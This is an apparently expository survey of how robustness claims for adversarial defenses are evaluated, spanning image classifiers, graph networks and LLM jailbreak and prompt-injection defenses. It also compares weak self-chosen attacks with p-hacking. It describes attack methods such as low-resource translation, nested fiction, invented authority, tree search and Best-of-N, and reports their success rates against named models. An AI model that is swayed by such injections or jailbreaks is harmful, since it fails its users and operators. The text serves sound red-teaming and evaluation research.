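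Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness, but their results for GPT-5 Mini fit that conclusion less well. The search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 75% of the time without it. This gap is 28 points, and with 80 cases, chance in which cases were chosen could explain only about 15. They expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

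They also warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They tested each defense the way its original paper did, so the 100% for Circuit Breakers and the 96% for MetaSecAlign refer to different tasks, attacks and definitions of success. The table's Protect AI row leaves out some attack goals that the detector made impossible, and the search ran only once per case, although its results vary considerably from run to run.

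### Old attacks or a live attacker

A static attack set is easy to run, and everyone can use the same one, but its attacks were written for a different target. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested how well such attacks transfer. It built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another, then replayed the attack sequences from 62 successful runs unchanged. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against other models. Transfer also depended on direction. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

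Developers can also train a model on published attacks, or on similar ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked recent Claude models with 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or wrapping it in a stock role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. A tree search, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt after seeing each reply, succeeded in 8.5% and 5.0%. An author who ran only the fixed disguises could have cited about 47,000 attempts per model while missing nearly all of the weakness.

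### People as attackers

People are often better than programs at attacking language models, whereas image researchers seldom needed human attackers because gradient methods did better than any person could. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), people attacked defended models over several turns of conversation. They succeeded on more than 70% of the goals in HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, while automated single-turn attacks had reported success rates below 10% against the same defenses. The human attacks differed in both the attacker and the number of turns, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

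The contest run by Nasr and colleagues drew more than 500 people and offered $20,000 in prizes. People broke all 29 of the scenarios that both they and the search attacked, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favors the people, because a scenario counts as broken if any of up to several hundred contestants broke it, whereas the search had a single run with no restarts. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. However, the organizers did not tell contestants which defense they faced, or whether there was one, so a better-informed crowd might have needed fewer tries.

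The contest also shows why a success rate needs a stated denominator. Between roughly 0% and 2.4% of submissions against MELON succeeded, depending on the model, yet contestants beat every challenge. For five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have made those models weaker. The percentage depends on the mix of skilled, unskilled and repetitive submissions as well as on the defense, and that mix differed between challenges.

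### Attempts, turns and memory

Jain and colleagues allowed each attacker up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered everything, but the defending model started afresh each time, like a chatbot whose user keeps opening new conversations. Three models played both roles in 945 contests. When Jain and colleagues scored only the first round, the attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over all 15 rounds the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the rounds ran out. (In the abstract for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Jain and colleagues gave a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

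Both sets of rates come from the same saved transcripts, and only the round at which scoring stops differs. However, an attacker built for a single attempt might have opened more aggressively, so the best single-attempt rate may be higher than 0% to 1%.

More attempts help partly through luck and partly through learning. Jain and colleagues separated the two in three scenarios. With the same limit of 15 attempts, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and one that could not won none. Attacks also succeeded more often when the defending model forgot each exchange (57.4% of contests) than when it remembered them (31.5%). The rate was lower still, at 14.8%, when the instructions were rewritten for a continuing conversation. "Fifteen attempts" therefore doesn't fully describe an attack budget, because fifteen new conversations and fifteen turns of one conversation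 give very different results.

The budget can also change which attack looks strongest, and so which one an author would sensibly report. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave 11 jailbreak methods the same number of calls to the target model. They define the success rate at budget $B$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR@}B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le b\le B}G(x_i,y_{i,b})$$

where $y_{i,b}$ is the reply to attempt $b$ at request $x_i$, and $G$ is 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success and 0 if not. With 5 calls against Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N, which just makes random changes to the request and tries again, on 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

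An author who matches the budget must still choose which attack to run. Against one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, two of the methods that He and colleagues allowed 100 calls had success rates of 0.0% and 97.0%. An author who had picked the first could truthfully have reported 100 attempts per request and no successes.

He and colleagues count calls to the target model because every attack without access to a model's internals has to make them, providers limit them, and outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed model. This count leaves out the attacker's own computation. For example, the method that reached 97.0% needs few calls to the target but many to the model that writes its prompts.

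### Who decides that an attack worked?

An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but a language model may refuse, comply, partly comply, or go off topic, and researchers usually use a program to decide whether the attack succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small models and scored the replies in three ways. One of the attacks translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It scored 96.0%, the highest of the eight, under keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7%, the lowest, when a language model rated how specific and convincing each reply was. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies chosen for final scoring from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back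 into English.

No judge was consistently the strictest. The third judge, a trained classifier, gave a score of zero to an attack based on nested fiction that the language-model judge scored at 37.3%. Without a reliable set of human labels, the disagreement doesn't show which judge is right. Nguyen and colleagues also leave some doubt about whether all three judges scored exactly the same replies.

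The chance that a judge wrongly records a success grows with the number of attempts, just as an attack's chance of success grows with restarts. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless replies for harmful ones, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of wrongly recording a success for a goal after 100 failed attempts. The measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the true rate only if the judge makes no such errors, which researchers could take for granted in image work.

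Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no attack. On a single try, every judge put the success rate at 0%. After 100 tries, it was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model. From their own informal reading, they put it at about 42%. So repeating requests does produce harmful replies, but keyword matching more than doubled the apparent effect.

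Franco used a panel of five models from different companies and counted an attack as successful if at least four agreed. Of the 6,840 replies that an earlier scorer had flagged, the strictest panel member confirmed 20.0% and the most lenient 66.5%. Because Franco kept the individual votes, the effect of the voting rule is easy to see, here for tree search and one-shot persuasion together:

| Votes required | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
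|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 is the weakest model under the loosest rule, and Fable 5.1 is the weakest under the other two. Fable 5 does best under all three. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of Fable 5.1's higher rates.

An author also has to decide how to count empty replies. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the attempts, and Franco counted those as failed attacks. Tree search succeeded in 5.0% of all attempts against Fable 5 but in 9.7% of those the model answered, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Both percentages are legitimate. Blocking a request does protect the public, but a low success rate that comes from blocking is weak evidence of how the model behaves once it answers.

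### Which goals are on the list?

Jain and colleagues tested a simple defense, a paragraph telling the model to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. Over six scenarios, it reduced successful attacks from 110 in 270 contests to 70. Nearly 60% of that reduction came from two scenarios in which the attacker invents an authority, where successes fell from 23 in 90 to none. In a scenario about protecting a password, attacks succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the defense. An author could have reported the same paragraph as a complete solution, a partial one or a failure, depending on which scenarios the paper included.

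Broad lists of goals have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the average success rate depends on how many goals of each kind the list includes. In Franco's tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time for goals involving psychological manipulation and never for goals involving software exploits. Exploits were among the weakest areas for Opus 4.8, with attacks succeeding 21.9% of the time.

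Authors can also make a list of test requests harder. For the GPT-5.2 system card, the report published with the model, OpenAI took a public list and removed the requests that all its models, including older ones, had consistently handled safely. This makes differences between models easier to see, but the resulting score can't be compared with one from the full list. OpenAI also attributed some of the errors in that test to the automated grader.

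### How laboratories report tests of their own models

A laboratory that tests its own model faces the same choices as a defense paper's author, and practice varies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports results for several attack budgets and uses two denominators. One test uses 1,804 prompt injections submitted in public competitions. At least one injection succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. Anthropic reports this test only for models that the competitors had not targeted, because targeted models tend to do worse, as Jain and colleagues' replays would predict.

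The card cites Nasr and colleagues' warning that fixed sets of attacks can mislead, and adds a test with an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without Anthropic's additional detectors for injections, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. With the detectors, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, and 18 scenarios had at least one success. In the coding part of the fixed test, the rate at 15 attempts was 0.3%. The scenarios differ, so the gap does not reflect the attacker's skill alone, but a reader who saw only the fixed test would have a very different idea of how well the model resists attacks.

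Progress also looks different depending on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, less than a third of the rate for Fable 5.1, but attacks still succeeded in 27 of its 40 scenarios.

Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually can't practice on the exact scenario or try 200 times unnoticed. But the test is also lenient to the model in one respect, because Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. The attack was therefore not fully adaptive to Fable 5.1.

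Readers can't calculate an attack's success rate over many attempts from its success rate on one. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that when the model was operating a computer through its screen, prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would reach 86%. Injections evidently succeed almost immediately in some scenarios and fail for a great many attempts in others, so a laboratory has to measure the success rate across the full range of attempt budgets.

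For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported average attack success rates per attempt. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, attacks written by OpenAI's own attacker model succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they came from the user, and 3.77% of the time when they were hidden in material that the Sol version of the model read. The 3.77% average could come from a few scenarios where attacks nearly always succeed or from many where they occasionally do, and these call for different repairs. Readers also can't use these figures to rank the two companies' models, because each company chose its own attacker and scenarios.

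Google's engineers write in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that they make their automated attacks as strong as they can, because a weak attack reveals little about how vulnerable a system is. Human effort is harder to measure on a common scale, but a laboratory can at least report it. Anthropic's September card records that one outside firm spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests testing Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and did not obtain a complete working exploit from that model alone.

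## Do broken defenses show selective choice, or weak attacks for other reasons?

An author who can choose among many attacks and settings could report only those that make a defense look strong. The best evidence on whether authors do this comes from four studies that re-attacked published defenses. The studies found weak attacks in nearly every original evaluation and often traced the weakness to a particular mistake. They found no case of an author running a stronger attack and leaving it out, but their methods could hardly have detected one.

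### Four re-evaluations

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Detectors try to flag adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. Six did much worse than reported against a stronger standard attack that was not designed to evade detectors. Attacks tailored to each detector evaded all ten, although one detector, which switches off parts of the network at random, required changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10. Seven of the ten had no available code, so Carlini and Wagner attacked reconstructions of those, which may differ from the originals.

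Athalye and colleagues examined every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that was presented, without proof, as able to withstand a white-box attacker. Seven of the nine deprived attackers of useful gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up. One had a reported accuracy of only 16%, under a smaller perturbation limit than most of the others used, because its authors had tested it with a strong attack.

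By 2020 most authors were trying adaptive attacks on their own defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked 13 defenses from the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported results for every one. Only three of the 13 papers lacked an adaptive attack, according to Carlini (2020) in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* Tramèr and colleagues' attacks still substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13 defenses, and the original authors confirmed the results for 12.

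The fourth study concerns graph neural networks, which classify the points of a network, such as papers linked by citations. The attacker adds or removes links. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) sorted 49 published defenses into categories and chose seven, usually the most cited in their category, before running any experiments. They also retuned the defenses to make them more robust. Adaptive attacks reduced robustness, measured by the area under the robustness curve, by 40% on average compared with the field's usual test. When the attacks targeted the whole graph, almost half of the defenses did worse than an undefended graph neural network. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran both sets of attacks themselves, so the 40% estimates how far the usual test overstates robustness. It is not based on the figures in the original papers.

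None of these studies used a random sample of defenses. The ICLR study comes closest to giving a failure rate, with seven out of nine, but it covers only one conference in one year. All 13 defenses in the 2020 study failed, as did all 12 language model defenses that Nasr and colleagues later tested, but both results depend on which defenses the attackers considered interesting. The graph study left out defenses trained on adversarial examples, the approach that had held up best for images.

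### Choosing settings that flatter the defense

If an author had tried many settings and kept the most favorable, the published accuracy should collapse when somebody makes small and obvious changes to the attack. This happened with Ensemble Diversity, a defense that trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong answers. Its authors reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues started from the authors' own code and model and strengthened the attack in stages:

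| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original: 10 steps, each a tenth of the limit | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| The different attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Larger steps removed almost half of the reported accuracy without requiring more computation. The original ten steps were together too short to move a pixel from one edge of the allowed range to the other, as were the seven steps of the attack that Mądry and colleagues used in training. That may also be why PGD did worse in the original paper than a nearly identical attack that starts from the unaltered image.

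The authors would have produced the same table if they had taken a ten-step attack as their default and never tried another. They stated their settings and shared their code, as did the teams behind all the other defenses in the 2020 study, at least on request. This makes deliberate deception less likely, but it doesn't show how they arrived at the settings.

Some authors also published evidence against their own defenses. Error Correcting Codes, a defense that combines many networks, reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The paper included the graph and argued that the falling curve was "crucial evidence" of real robustness. Anyone who recognized the problem and wanted to hide it would have ended the graph at a smaller limit.

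### Stopping once the defense looks good

Authors may also work hard on an attack while it could embarrass them by breaking their defense, and stop once it fails. Their published papers would then contain half-developed attacks whose failures they never investigated.

People who set out to break a defense have a reason to continue when an attack fails. The detector that switches off parts of the network still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They found that their loss function varied too widely in size for gradient descent to work well. They replaced it with the average loss over several fixed random versions of the network, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. The attackers had nothing to publish when their first attack failed, while the detector's inventors would have had an encouraging result.

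Mixup Inference's authors may have stopped improving their attack too soon. The defense blends each input with other images and averages the model's answers. On an adversarially trained model, their adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defense. Tramèr and colleagues regard this as a warning sign, since knowledge of a defense should help an attacker. The original attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting images. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in every step of the attack, which lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%. The same network scored 42.5% without blending.

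The appendix to the Mixup paper describes something close to the stronger attack, but the code ran the weaker one. The authors may have planned to run the stronger attack and stopped when the weaker one gave a good result, or they may have described their code incorrectly, and the published files are consistent with both explanations.

Carlini thinks incentives favor ending an evaluation early. Researchers who spend six months on a defense and then break it have nothing to publish, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini doubts that anyone sets out to do a bad evaluation and suspects authors don't find time for hard work that nobody requires. Carlini has broken dozens of defenses and corresponded with many of their authors, but still sees their motives from the outside.

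### Lack of skill at attacking

An author who lacks skill may make a serious attempt, describe it openly and still aim the attack at the wrong target. The clearest example is Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, which Tramèr and colleagues initially expected to survive. The defense trains one detector per class. Each detector $i$ gives an image $x$ a score $h_i(x)$, and the model picks the class with the highest score, or rejects the image if even that score is low. The authors designed an adaptive attack that searched for an altered image $x'$ with a high value of

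$$\max_{i\neq y} h_i(x')$$

where $y$ is the correct class. This seems sensible, because the attacker wants a wrong class to score highly. But suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class 3. A change that raises both by 4 increases the attack's objective from 3 to 7, yet the model still gives the right answer. The attacker needs a wrong class to overtake all the others, so Tramèr and colleagues took each wrong class $t$ in turn and maximized

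$$h_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t} h_i(x')$$

Once class $t$ was ahead, they raised its score further so that the model would not reject the image. With the rejection threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training. More steps or restarts would not have fixed the original attack, because even perfectly optimizing its objective could produce an image that the model classifies correctly. Authors trying to make their defense look good would have had easier ways than designing a plausible attack with a subtle flaw.

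In some fields nearly everyone used the same weak test. Graph researchers usually prepared their attack on an undefended network and then applied the altered graph to the defense, a practice so common that many papers didn't mention it. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that authors almost never ran PGD on the defense itself. Many had also built their defense around a property of one known attack, such as its tendency to link dissimilar points, which an informed attacker can avoid. *GPromptShield* (2026), a newer graph defense paper, gives the same reason for the weakness of earlier defenses. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar habit among researchers who try to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. They kept testing with fixed attacks and settings, even though their defenses changed the gradients those attacks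 relied on. An author who follows such a convention may not have compared several attacks and picked the weakest.

Two of the seven graph papers included adaptive attacks but still overestimated robustness. One was earlier work by Geisler, who later helped lead the re-evaluation that lowered its estimate. Geisler still had an interest in the defense, but the later study used stronger attacks.

Authors who lacked skill could still know about the problem. By 2020, researchers had published the necessary attack techniques and detailed advice on testing. Carlini was most troubled by papers that wrongly argued, at length, that their results did not come from obstructing gradient descent. Their authors knew about this kind of failure but did not recognize it in their own work.

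### Coding errors

A coding error leaves firmer evidence than the other explanations, because someone can correct it and rerun the test. Sabre, the IEEE S&P 2024 defense that reported more than 60% accuracy where about 10% is the maximum, also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%). *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces the problem to a single line of the evaluation code, which made the attack use an approximate gradient instead of the real one. Correcting that line reduced accuracy to 0%.

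When Carlini told the Sabre authors about the error, they replied that the released code was incomplete and supplied a version with a component that the paper had not described. This version had the opposite error, omitting the approximation where the attack needed it, and another one-line change broke the defense. The third version came more than six weeks after Carlini sent them the second attack, and he broke it by disabling one line.

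It isn't always clear whether a flaw in an attack is an error. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, another defense in the 2020 study, included its own version of PGD. The code left out the operation that turns the gradient into a step of fixed size for every pixel. When a model is very confident, the gradient can be 100,000 times smaller than usual, and without that operation the attack barely changes the input. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake, but the authors told them the omission was deliberate.

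Innocent errors should sometimes make a defense look weaker than it is. Authors are likely to find those errors, because they check their code after a surprisingly bad result and have less reason to check it after a good one. The errors that reach publication would then mostly favor the defense, even if nobody intended it.

Attackers have the opposite incentive. *Keep It Real* (2025) cites an attack by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that a highly ranked defense, a multi-resolution ensemble, was still very vulnerable. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that the attack's code allowed changes of up to 160 brightness levels when the limit was 8. With the limit enforced, the defense kept some of its robustness. Published breaks therefore need checking too, so the confirmations from 12 groups of authors in the 2020 study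 are valuable.

### Limited computation

If authors lacked the compute for a better attack, their papers should contain short attacks on defenses that need a lot of compute to attack, and accuracy should fall when someone uses more. The defense k-Winners Take All fits this well. It makes the model's output jump after tiny changes to the input, so the gradient at any one point is useless. Its authors used attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for their adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points at each of 100 steps. Few authors would think of using that much computation, which comes to two million gradients per image.

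In other cases the authors overestimated how much computation a stronger attack would need. One ICLR 2018 defense resized and padded each image at random, and its authors dismissed an attack on a larger set of these random changes as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of the changes at each step and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. Computation explains even less about Ensemble Diversity, where the larger steps needed no more of it.

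Attackers also have limited computing power and time. Tramèr and colleagues did not test one version of a defense called ME-Net because training it would have taken about ten years of processor time. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to develop a first working attack on one graph defense and three days for another. Three days is short compared with the months that authors work on a defense, but they may not know in advance that three days will be enough.

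### Attacks that nobody reported

A successful break proves that a stronger attack was possible, but not that the defense's authors had already run one. The four re-evaluations relied on papers, code and correspondence, not on surveys of authors or records of peer review. In the 2020 study, 12 groups confirmed that the new attacks worked, but this does not show what they had tried before publication. Sabre's successive code versions show how its authors responded to Carlini, but not which attacks they ran before submitting the paper.

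Publication can also favor defenses tested with weak attacks, even if no author chose an attack selectively. Suppose 100 groups each build a useless defense and choose one attack in good faith, and ten of them choose an attack too weak to break it. Only those ten get an accuracy high enough to submit, so every published figure is too high even though no group compared attacks or hid a result. Carlini estimates that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between 50 and 100 defense papers, with too few expert reviewers to check them. The ICLR study and the 2020 study drew only on accepted papers, so they can't separate what authors chose to report from what reviewers chose to accept.

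## Is a weak self-chosen attack the same fault as p-hacking?

Psychologists and defense authors both choose the tests for their own claims, and both can end up choosing tests that favor them. But a psychologist who p-hacks runs too many tests and reports the one that found an effect, whereas someone with a weak defense runs too few attacks, or attacks that are too weak, and reports that they failed. Some of psychology's reforms therefore help with defense papers, but others would not address this problem.

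### How to find an effect that doesn't exist

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) ran a real experiment to support an impossible claim, that listening to a song makes people younger. Students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then gave their dates of birth. After adjusting for fathers' ages, the researchers found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of 0.040. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real effect, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.05 significant.

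The data were genuine, but the first write-up reported only 20 of the 34 students Simmons and colleagues had tested. It omitted a third group, which heard a children's song, and didn't mention that the researchers had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. It also left out many other questions they had asked, including ones about political orientation and the square root of 100. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

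They then used simulations to measure how much such choices matter. Each simulated study compared groups of 20 people whose scores came from the same normal distribution, so every significant difference was a false positive. A researcher who plans one test and runs only that test gets a false positive 5% of the time. The other rates come from 15,000 simulated samples:

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives |
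|---|---|
| Run one planned test | 5% |
| A: use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| B: add 10 people per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C: adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| D: run three conditions and report any two or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 articles to see how psychologists handle suspiciously fast reaction times. Some discarded the fastest 2.5%, while others discarded anything below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. Any of these rules is defensible, so they argue that a researcher who hopes for a particular result can easily become convinced, without being dishonest, that the rule which produces it is the right one. Defense authors are in a similar position when they choose the number of steps and restarts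 for their own attacks.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher can go wrong after running only one test. Write $y$ for the data, $\phi$ for the choices made in the analysis, and $T$ for the resulting test statistic. They distinguish, among other procedures,

$$T(y;\phi),\qquad T(y;\phi(y)),\qquad T(y;\phi_{\text{best}}(y))$$

A researcher can fix the analysis choices $\phi$ before seeing the data, or try many analyses and report the best. Gelman and Loken think what usually happens is between these two. The researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

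Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either way the researcher runs one sensible test, but so many datasets would have led to a significant result that the p-value no longer means what it should. They regret the spread of the term "p-hacking" because researchers who know they ran only one analysis assume that the criticism can't apply to them.

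Defense authors also follow a forking path if they check their attack code only when a result is bad for their defense. Both p-hacking and choosing a weak attack can happen in good faith, so good faith doesn't distinguish them.

### The case for the comparison

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, find two of psychology's bad habits in machine learning. One is HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), which in machine learning can mean testing various ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising. The other is p-hacking, which they compare to searching through a model's settings until one gives the desired result. They recognize that the analogy is limited because machine learning is fundamentally an applied discipline, whereas psychology is an empirical and theoretical one.

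*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares psychology with machine learning. Psychologists implicitly search for statistical significance, and machine-learning researchers implicitly search for a score that beats the best published one. Machine-learning researchers often don't report how many models they trained or what negative results they got before the result they highlight. The published score is then closer to the best case than to what a reader should expect.

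A weak attack is even closer to selective tuning, in which researchers tune their own method carefully and neglect the methods they compare it with. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2023) includes both selective tuning and p-hacking in its list of 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions. In a defense paper, the attack is the neglected method, because the author wants it to fail. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which better tuning of older methods removed the apparent advantage of newer ones. Re-evaluations of defenses removed their apparent advantage in the same way, by giving PGD larger steps or more of them. But the inventors of an older method may complain if someone tunes it badly, while the adaptive attack on a new defense often has no inventor except the defense's own author.

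Neither comparison of the two fields measures how often defense authors select their results. Bell and Kampman cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing, and suggest that machine-learning researchers could easily run a similar one. Surveying defense authors would provide evidence of how often they select results, which re-attacking their defenses cannot.

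Such a survey should ask for reasons. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed researchers from nine published studies about analyses they had tried. In 45% of recorded instances, the researcher had been looking for a better result, and in 30% the original plan had turned out to be wrong or unworkable. Researchers left analyses out of the paper about as often because they thought them incorrect (31%) as because they preferred another result (29%). Liu and colleagues did not intend these percentages as estimates of how common each practice is, and most of the nine interviewees were junior researchers in one field. Still, a defense author who omits an attack may honestly believe that the attack's code was faulty.

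### More tests or fewer?

If a psychologist runs $k$ independent tests for effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one is significant is $1-0.95^k$. That is 5% for one test, 23% for five and 64% for 20. For an image classifier scored by the worst case per input, let $\hat R_k$ be the robust accuracy after $k$ attacks. Then

$$R\le\hat R_{k+1}\le\hat R_k$$

where $R$ is the true robust accuracy. Each additional test gives the psychologist another chance at a false discovery. Each additional attack leaves the defense author's figure where it was or brings it closer to the truth.

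A defense author can imitate a p-hacker by running several attacks and reporting only the one that succeeded least often. For example, *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) tested six configurations of an attack on defended language models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. One configuration succeeded 20% of the time against a defense called RepBend and 2% against one called Circuit Breakers, while another succeeded 2% of the time against RepBend and 12% against Circuit Breakers. By reporting only one configuration, the inventors of either defense could have claimed a 2% attack success rate and a clear win over the other.

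Unlike a p-hacker, a defense author doesn't need to search for a favorable result. Simmons and colleagues could not have known in advance that controlling for father's age would make their result significant, so they had to try different analyses. A defense author can usually guess beforehand that an attack will be weaker if it has fewer steps, fewer restarts and no knowledge of the defense. The author can then run just one weak attack and have no other results to hide.

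A reader can use the same knowledge to tell from "10 steps, one run" which way a robustness figure is likely to be wrong, but can't tell the direction of the error from "adjusted for father's age". This works for most attack settings but not all, since extra random starts weakened one library's version of APGD.

Simmons and colleagues' main remedy for p-hacking is for authors to disclose every measure they collected and every condition they ran. An honest list would have discredited the Beatles study. But a defense author who ran only one ten-step attack can disclose it and still report an accuracy that is far too high. Kannan and colleagues disclosed eight attacks on logit pairing, all too short or too restricted to reveal the defense's weakness.

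### How a false claim gets corrected

Simmons and colleagues explain that a failed replication in psychology is never conclusive, because an experiment can fail to find an effect for many reasons. A successful attack on an image classifier is conclusive for that image, because anybody with the model can run the altered image through it and check that the change is within the limit. The number of attempts doesn't matter. If an attacker restarts PGD 10,000 times and reports only the run that worked, the adversarial example is still real, whereas one significant result picked from 10,000 psychology tests would be worthless as evidence.

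Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes this asymmetry for computer security in general. Observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. The claim that a defense is sufficient therefore always remains open to correction. (For some models and narrowly defined changes, a mathematical proof can do what observation cannot.)

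Defense papers are better than much of machine learning in that their claims are easier to refute. Hullman and colleagues complain that a typical claim, that a method reached some accuracy on some dataset, is nearly impossible to refute with new data. A claim of robustness covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, so a stronger attack can refute it, but few researchers attempt this.

With language models, the attacker can p-hack too, because the program that judges the replies can wrongly count a failed attack as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human labels and distinguishes two ways of exploiting their errors. GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's score to guide its search, so it may find prompts whose harmless replies the judge flags as harmful. Other attacks may exploit the errors by accident, when the attacker samples many replies and keeps any that the judge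 flags.

An attacker who relies on such a judge has the same problem as the psychologist, and the inequality for $\hat R_k$ no longer holds. More attempts could push a language model's measured robustness below its true value.

### A null result from a test with little power

The statistical mistake most like a weak attack is treating a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) say that misreading non-significant findings is a far greater problem than confusing statistical significance with clinical importance. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 100. A trial with 20 patients has an 82% chance of seeing no harm at all. Even if the researchers ran that trial honestly and reported every measurement, it would be wrong to conclude that the drug is safe.

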